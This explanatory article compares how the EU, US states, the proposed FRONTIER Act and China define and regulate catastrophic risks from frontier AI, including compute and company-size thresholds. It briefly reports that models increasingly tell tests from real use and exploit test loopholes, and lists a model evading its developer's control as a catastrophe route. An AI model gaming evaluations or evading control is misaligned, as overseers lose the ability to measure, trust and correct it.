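# How governments regulate catastrophic and societal risks from generative AI

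## Generative AI, frontier models and the main rules so far

Generative AI is artificial intelligence, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. Most of the safety rules that governments have written since 2023 concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Regulators fear that these models could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. They also worry about slower damage to public life from things like forged video and mass manipulation.

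The rules vary a good deal in legal force but less in content. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and industry schemes up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that nearly all of them share the same core, in which the developer writes and publishes a plan for handling severe risks.

### How developers make and release a model

A generative model is a very large file of numbers, which nobody chooses by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes the model as a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. At first the weights are random and the output is gibberish. To train a language model, a program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's guess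 at the next word with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. Several laws use it to decide which models they cover.

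Pre-training yields a base model, which can continue almost any text, including harmful text. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to behave usefully and acceptably, using chosen examples and rewards for answers that human raters prefer or that a computer can verify. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. This creates a difficulty for lawmakers, because a figure for training compute leaves out the computing a model uses to answer.

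The developer then adds ordinary software around the model, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models. Safeguards can be built into either the model or the surrounding software, but a filter in the surrounding software gives no protection when someone runs the model without that software.

Whether a model's weights leave the company depends on how the company releases the model. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers and users send requests through a website or a programming interface, so the company can watch for misuse, fix faults or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, and the company cannot recall the copies. Users can also retrain the model, and a little retraining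 can remove the refusals that the developer put in.

Open release also has benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, and a country with no leading laboratory can run one on its own terms. In a foreword to the review by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw listed responsible openness among the things the Global South needs from AI policy. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so a capability that one company holds back may soon be downloadable from another.

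### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Testers use dangerous-capability tests, usually before release, to find out whether a model could give real help with something like carrying out a cyberattack or producing a pathogen. They set tasks that stand in for the steps a criminal would have to take. They might give the model a program with a planted flaw and see whether it can find and exploit it. Or they might give novices a laboratory problem and compare those who have the model's help with those who have only a search engine. In a related exercise called red teaming, people attack the model to find weaknesses and ways around its safeguards.

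These tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into the practice server can evidently break into servers of that sort, but a failure may reflect poor prompting or tools rather than a lack of skill. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release. On the other hand, high scores on standard benchmarks often overstate how useful a model is in practice.

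In 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released them anyway, with additional safeguards. Much of the later legislation concerns whether a company should be free to make that decision alone.

### From ChatGPT to Mythos

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the political response took up most of the following year. According to CSIS, OpenAI itself called for powerful models to be licensed, while the European Union hurried to revise an AI law it had begun drafting before such systems were widely used. China issued rules for generative AI services in July 2023. In November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.

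Enthusiasm for regulation then declined, especially in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an ambitious safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 with a programme of deregulation, and the international summits shifted their focus to investment and adoption. Policymakers struggled partly because evidence was limited. If they acted early, they might lock in rules that did not work, but if they waited for proof, the harm might happen first.

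On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The model could find software vulnerabilities on its own and had already identified thousands of "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers did not know about and so had not fixed. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted the same day that these included flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

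Anthropic gave access only to participants in Project Glasswing, so that defenders could fix the flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and they had $100 million in usage credits for the model. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released closed frontier models.

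Anthropic said Mythos is strong in security because it is good at understanding and modifying complex software, which is what paying customers want from a coding model. A regulator therefore cannot forbid the dangerous ability without also restricting the useful one. It can still control who gets access, when, and after what checks.

Mythos changed the Trump administration's course more clearly than it changed anyone else's. According to CSIS, the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release, for the first time under this president. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly discussed a possible order requiring models with security implications to be "proven safe" first. The order Trump issued in June was milder and made participation voluntary for companies. California and New York had already passed frontier AI laws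 by the end of 2025, so Mythos cannot explain those laws, but it made it harder for Washington to argue that they were unnecessary.

### Codes, statutes, orders and treaties

A voluntary code is a list of practices that companies choose to follow, with no penalty for ignoring it. Such a code can still be tied to binding law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is non-binding, but following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the binding EU AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

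A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It binds people outside government, and regulators and courts can enforce it. Until it becomes law, the text is a bill and binds nobody. In the US, this also requires the president or governor to sign the bill, or the legislature to override a veto. The EU AI Act is a regulation, the European form of statute that applies in every member state without separate national legislation. In China, ministries rather than the legislature issued the generative AI measures, but companies must still obey them.

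An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can impose requirements on private companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the executive branch, and the next president can revoke it without Congress. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and those states usually have to pass their own laws before it affects companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, reports in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. States will work through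 this body, whose purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI development.

### Who holds which powers

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the EU also attends. It cannot make law, but it can agree a text and ask companies to follow it, as it did with the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. The G7 assigned follow-up to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects data and sets common standards. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a public website where developers describe how they apply the code, though it cannot fine companies that don't take part. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by an advocacy group, counts 25 organisations that had published reports by 4 May 2026.

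The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these powers.

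The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test AI models. Both began as AI safety institutes and changed their names in 2025. They have technical staff and can access models before release if the companies agree, but they cannot fine a developer or forbid a release. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. AISI published a review in December 2025 that drew on its research into more than 30 frontier systems.

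Other parts of government can be more forceful. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the federal government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. The models returned on 1 July, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's..." (Lawfare, October 2026). The strongest American intervention therefore came from trade law, which Congress did not write for chatbots.

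The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules, receive reports of serious incidents and license private bodies to assess developers.

The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

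### The main instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI services (July 2023) | Binding ministerial rules | In force since 15 August 2023; ministries have since added rules on labelling and human-like chatbots |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (October 2023) | Voluntary code of 11 actions | In use, with public reporting through the OECD |
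| EU AI Act (June 2024) | Statute (EU regulation) | In force in stages; duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement of them since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | State statute | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | State statute | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order on access to models before release (June 2026) | Executive order | In effect; companies choose whether to take part |
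| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | State statute | Signed on 6 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Federal bill | Not law; referred to House committees on 23 July 2026 |

The Illinois law goes further than the California and New York statutes by requiring a yearly independent third-party audit, which both states dropped from their final texts (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). It also adds reporting duties (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

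All three state laws could be weakened by court challenges or by preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act would create a single national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, presents it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

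The bill has little time left. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action since the referral to committee. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

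## Which harms count as catastrophic, systemic or societal

Nearly all of these rules rest on a developer's plan for severe risks. A company must look for the risks that the law treats as severe, plan for them, and report some of the incidents they cause. The rules mostly leave other harms to the company's judgement or to other laws. American lawmakers define severe risks by the number of casualties and the amount of property damage. The EU defines them by the kind of harm and how advanced the model is. China's main framework lists almost thirty risks but is not binding.

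### The American definitions

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. In the text that Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces, "very large" means that more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or that property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have played its part in one of three ways:

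- It gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

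The FRONTIER Act, in the text that Rep. Trahan's office published, has nearly the same wording as California's law, with a few important changes. One is that it adds cyber weapons to the listed weapons. California's law counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes attacks in which a criminal directs the model at every step, however much damage results. The federal bill would close this gap, which is significant given what Mythos could do.

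Another change, however, may narrow the bill's coverage. It replaces California's "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available". If a downloadable open-weight model already gives the same help, a developer could argue that its own model adds nothing that the public lacks. The bill's exclusion for public information does not count what other models can provide as public, but the weapons provision has no such qualification.

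CSIS found that every state frontier bill it compared covers weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes committed by AI with little human control. California then added loss of control, and New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill followed. All four set their casualty threshold at 50.

### The European definition

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a casualty figure. Under Article 3(65), reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, health, safety, fundamental rights, public security or society more widely. It must also be able to spread at scale along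 the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

The Code of Practice turns this into a working list. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
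- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company decides for itself which other risks its model poses and whether they are systemic. To do so, it works through a broad set of examples, including major accidents, discrimination, the concentration of power, and risks to privacy, economic security, democratic processes and non-human welfare.

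### China's framework

Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as a guide for future technical standards. The framework warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also covers loss of human control, criminals who build "malicious models" on open-source ones, falling demand for labour, and emotional dependence on chatbots. Its suggested remedies include keeping weapons data out of training and installing "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

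How much weight the more serious entries carry is unclear. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary reported by China Daily (2025) that a newly added principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival. But a large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Sheehan and Singer note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding rules so far, and they expect that to continue.

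### Four cases

The following cases are invented.

| Case | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act and Code | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical attack, planned with a model's help, kills 40 people | No, unless it also seriously injures at least 11 others | Same as California | Yes | Yes |
| A manipulation campaign changes an election result and injures nobody | No | No | Yes, if the risk is specific to the most advanced models | Yes, as a risk from content |
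| Thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet misused them | A risk to plan for, but not an incident | Yes, as a critical safety incident | Yes, as a security failure | No clear match |
| A cyberattack cuts the power; businesses lose $2 billion but little property is damaged | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the attack is large and sophisticated | No clear match |

Deaths and serious injuries count together towards the American threshold, so the chemical attack falls short only if few survivors are seriously injured. The definitions also cover risk before any attack happens. If a model could help someone make a nerve agent capable of killing thousands, the developer must address that risk in its plan, regardless of how much harm a particular attack does. The toll matters more afterwards, when the company must decide whether a catastrophic risk has materialised and so whether it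 has an incident to report. Neither American text makes clear whether an attempt at mass murder that kills 40 people counts as such an incident.

In the EU, the attack falls under the first specified risk, which has no minimum death toll, and CSIS notes that one death is enough for a "serious incident". If the attacker had used a home-made bomb instead, the American weapons route would not apply, however many people died. In the EU, the bombing would fall outside the four specified risks, and the developer would have to judge for itself whether the risk was systemic.

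The stolen election is a societal risk because it damages public life without deaths or physical destruction. It fails the American tests both because it involves no casualties or property damage and because persuasion is not one of the listed routes. The European Code names manipulation directly and mentions damage to democratic processes. In China, the binding rules matter more than the framework. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) notes that the 2023 generative AI measures require security assessments for services with "public opinion attributes". Beijing's concern, however, is the party's hold on public opinion rather than the fairness of a vote.

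The two American texts treat the stolen weights differently. California counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so the theft alone would be enough. The federal version makes more sense as an early warning, since a regulator who hears of the theft only after someone is hurt can do little about it. Signatories of the European Code must protect weights against theft, and a theft would probably qualify as a "serious cybersecurity breach", one of the serious incidents that CSIS lists. The Code sensibly exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The nearest entry that Sheehan and Singer describe in China's framework is the malicious model that a criminal might build later.

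Whether income lost in the power cut counts depends on the meaning of "property". California's definition includes intangible property, and a lawyer might argue that this covers lost sales, but income that a business never earned is not obviously property that it has lost. The FRONTIER Act expressly excludes a fall in the value of shares and does not mention lost income. A long power cut could still qualify if it led to deaths in hospitals or unheated homes. The cause also matters. If an AI agent that helped to run the grid caused the power cut by mistake, there would be no attack or crime, and the American definitions would not apply unless the agent had also evaded control.

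European signatories must assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whatever form the losses take. It is less clear whether they must report such an attack, because CSIS's list of incidents requires a "serious and irreversible" disruption, and power outages can usually be reversed.

### The case for a narrow definition

Supporters of the American approach argue that a company should know what the law expects of it. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Testers can find out whether a model helps novices with a chemical weapon, but they would struggle to test for harm to society as a whole. This is a good argument for the weapons route, but much of the remaining wording is less clear, and lawyers can argue for years about "foreseeable",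 "materially contribute" and "meaningful human oversight".

Supporters also argue that every added category of harm brings more tests and more paperwork. That must be true, but the FRONTIER Act would require a published safety plan only from groups that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For companies of that size, the cost of one more set of tests is a fairly weak objection.

More evidence supports the political premise. Members of Congress who disagree about discrimination or online speech can agree that AI should not help anyone make nerve gas. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors come from both parties and drew the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. California's experience also supports the premise. SB 1047, which had a lower damage threshold of $500 million and also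 covered grave harm to public safety and security, was vetoed, while the narrower SB 53 became law. However, SB 1047 also included a shutdown requirement and duties for computing providers, so the veto is only weak evidence that its broader definition was the problem.

The argument also depends on other laws covering the harms that the definition leaves out. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists what the bill would leave in place, including generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, and state rules for those who deploy and use AI. This works for fraud, which was already illegal before chatbots, but not for harms that no other law addresses.

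The main objection to the single-incident rule is that it misses harm that builds up. Suppose a model, acting without human oversight, steals $500,000 from each of 3,000 small businesses over a year. The total is $1.5 billion, but no single theft is close to the threshold. Prosecutors might call the thefts one campaign and therefore one incident, but neither American text defines "incident". The rule also misses slower damage that involves no incident, such as a gradual loss of trust in photographs.

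Critics can also fairly call the number arbitrary. CSIS records that earlier state bills used 100 deaths before California settled on 50, and there is no obvious reason why the fifty-first victim should change a company's duties. Defenders usually reply that every legal limit looks arbitrary in cases close to it, and that nobody can forecast an attack precisely enough to tell 40 deaths from 60. If so, the number is shorthand for "mass casualties". This is a reasonable way to write a law, but it gives up some of the precision that a number was supposed to provide.

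### The case for a broad definition

The broad approach comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces it to bank runs and the 2008 financial crisis, when the failure of some institutions brought down others. In finance, a systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than just one of its parts. Courts, elections and labour markets are also systems, and they can break down without anyone being killed.

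Hacker and colleagues give a reason to regulate the model and not just each use of it. Hundreds of products may depend on the same model, so one bias in it can distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Each rejected applicant and each employer sees only one unfair decision, and the damage shows up when someone looks at all the decisions together. The developer is better placed to correct the bias at its source.

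Finally, nobody can list every harm of a new technology in advance, and open wording lets regulators respond to new harms without a new statute. But such wording is vague. "Significant impact", "at scale" and "society as a whole" are not quantified, so two honest compliance officers could produce different lists of the harms they cover. Hacker and colleagues complain that people often treat systemic risk as something they will know when they see it. The Code reduces this problem for the four risks it specifies, but for any other risk a signatory still has to guess what the European AI Office will expect.

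The same three scholars also argue that the definition is too narrow, because the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They set out three ways to read this:

- The whole category of risk must be new. Hardly anything would then qualify, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in the others.
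- The risk need only arise from a capability that advanced models have, even if older models share it. Ordinary text generation would be enough, and large-scale discrimination could qualify.

Hacker and colleagues prefer something closer to the last reading but conclude that the second prevails. The second reading has awkward results. An image model that makes fake nude pictures of thousands of women may cause severe harm, but the risk is not systemic if older models do it just as well. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status because a rival releases a better one, even though the first model is as dangerous as before. It is also unclear how an attack on equal treatment or truthful public debate counts as an impact on the EU "market", unless courts read that word broadly.

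The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they urged the Commission to enforce them only for risks specific to the frontier. Three of the four specified risks also appear in some form in the American texts. The Code's largest practical addition is manipulation. Fundamental rights, which often feature in descriptions of the European approach, are mentioned only briefly under that heading.

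### How much risk is acceptable

No AI model is perfectly safe, so as well as naming the risks, a regulator judging a company's plan needs some idea of how much of each risk the company may take.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The obvious way to compare them is to multiply the size of each outcome by its probability. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people, the expected loss is 100 lives. If the developer expects the same model to save 1,000 lives through medical research, its safeguards would be adequate by this method, even if the attack were nine times as likely.

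This test allows more danger as models become more useful. It also compares total benefits with total risks, so a company whose model's benefits already exceed its risks could pass without adding a cheap safeguard that would make the model safer. The people who benefit may not be the ones in danger. The bill also provides no common unit for comparing lives, profits and scientific progress.

Under the bill, licensed private assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs) would apply the test to the largest developers. Each IVO would propose its own metrics when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. In practice, the IVOs and the Under Secretary would set the limit that Congress left open.

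Under the European Code, each company that signs sets the initial standard for judging its own risks. For each specified risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable. It must add a safety margin for errors in testing, and it may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. The tiers make it harder for a company to change its standard quietly after a bad result. But they measure a model's capabilities rather than the likelihood of a disaster, and the company may give its risk estimate in words, such as "moderate".

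Levy and Perl found no major AI framework that defines acceptable risk in numbers. They contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. Testers would then use statistical sampling to calculate an upper limit on the system's real failure rate, which doesn't require seeing inside the model.

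The first step alone would be an improvement, because an official would have to defend a figure in public. The second is much harder for a general-purpose model. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion independent trials without a failure. Chatbots are far less reliable than that. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which small changes to the wording of a harmful request switched leading models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Their method also covers only failures under random variation, such as a braking system that misreads a slightly altered image. It excludes deliberate attacks, such as when someone who wants a chemical weapon keeps rewording the request until the model complies.

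## Which models and companies the rules cover

A company has to plan for these risks only if the law covers both the company and its model. Lawmakers decide this with three tests: how much computation the developer used to train the model, how large the company is, and whether a regulator has individually named the model as covered, which is called designation. The EU uses compute and designation, while the American texts use compute and company size.

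| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Who can change the coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10^23 operations, as an indicator | No test | The Commission, by revising its guidelines |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10^25, as a presumption | No test | The Commission, which can move the level or designate a model below it |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the fuller duties | The legislature |
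| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Two higher tiers, based on revenue and AI spending | The Under Secretary, who can only raise the levels |

### The compute levels

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a written prompt. Training a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers, including the weights) takes roughly that many operations. The threshold is only an indicator. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it cannot perform a wide range of tasks.

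The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most advanced and so poses systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass this level, even if training has not started. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot cite good safeguards as grounds for an exception, because a model that needs them still poses the risk.

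The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and comes from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order. California's definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The FRONTIER Act also counts later changes, but only "substantial" ones, a term it leaves the Under Secretary to define.

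Compute appeals to lawmakers because a company can estimate it before the model exists, whereas testers can measure a dangerous capability only afterwards. It also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

### A worked example

For most large language models, training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is there because, for each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the program calculates how to adjust the model.

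Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

In the EU, the developer would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. California's SB 53 would not apply, because the model's training compute would be little more than a third of the law's threshold.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The same training would take about 65 days on 16,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second at their peak and run at 40 per cent of that speed.

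If the developer then spends another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning to make the model better at programming, the total reaches 1.06 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model in California. It would probably become one under the FRONTIER Act too, since a change that triples the compute is hard to call insubstantial. But a total this close to the threshold could be disputed. The Commission allows a 30 per cent error in estimates, while California's definition gives neither a method of estimation nor a margin of error.

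If the original developer does the extra training, the European Commission regards the result as the same model. If another company does it, that company normally takes on the duties once its own training exceeds a third of the original compute, here 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The extra training would easily exceed that, and the company would have to notify the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model of its own.

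### Company size

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. Its heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the increase among several changes that addressed opponents' objections. According to CSIS, New York's final text and the Massachusetts bill combine the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

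The FRONTIER Act has two higher tiers, both based on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the first tier covers developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and the second covers those with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion. Developers in the first tier must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those in the second must also hire an IVO.

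Spending is a better measure than revenue, because an AI company can build a very powerful model long before it earns much. California would treat a start-up that had spent $2 billion on frontier models in three years and earned $60 million as a small developer, while the federal bill would put it in the first tier. But that tier requires both spending and revenue, so a laboratory that spent as much to build the most capable system it could, and had sold little or nothing, would have the lightest duties under both texts.

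The argument for a size test is that paperwork burdens small firms more, but a small firm's model can be just as dangerous as a large firm's. For now the test makes little practical difference, because few organisations can pay for 10^26 operations unless they are very large or very well funded. That will change as computing gets cheaper. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

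### Designation and outdated levels

To cover dangerous models that fall below the threshold of 10^25 operations, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For models that power AI agents, the Commission has indicated that autonomy and tool use could be decisive. The duties begin when the company learns of the decision, and it must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

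The drawback is that a company cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model, as it could with a compute threshold. California's legislators preferred certainty, and removed a provision from an earlier version of SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust the law's coverage by regulation. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes.

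Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. Lawmakers chose 10^25 in 2023 to identify the most advanced models, and many ordinary models now exceed it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The scientist Yoshua Bengio, who supports regulation, also backed a revision. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

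Raising the compute threshold would remove models that are no longer near the frontier, but better training methods let developers get more capability from the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and it provides no way to designate a smaller model. Congress would have to pass another law to cover a model that matched Mythos with only 10^25 operations.

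### How many models pass each level

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models exceed each compute threshold. The most recent count CSIS gives, from the research group Epoch AI, is for May 2026 and lists three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The three do not include Mythos, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier, so the true number above 10^26 is probably higher.

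A separate Epoch AI list has 33 models at or above 10^25 and 22 more that might be, even though it includes nothing newer than mid-2025. The totals differ partly because this list includes speculative estimates. For many models, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, while the CSIS count puts it above.

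Many more models exceed lower compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Far fewer seem to have duties in Europe so far, partly because models already on sale by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. One basic duty is to publish a summary of the training data. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) identified roughly 60 models that had published a summary or should have.

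Epoch AI also projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more than 200 by 2030. If that is roughly right, the American level will soon have the same problem as the European one.

The uncertainty matters for enforcement. An outsider would need the size of a model and its dataset to use the formula, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers increasingly withhold these figures. Regulators therefore depend on companies to report their own compute honestly. In Europe, Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish a list of all systemic-risk models, which should eventually replace some of the guesswork.

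### Small models with large teachers

Compute is a poor guide to the danger of a model made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger, stronger "teacher". The student is usually weaker than its teacher but much more capable than its own compute would suggest.

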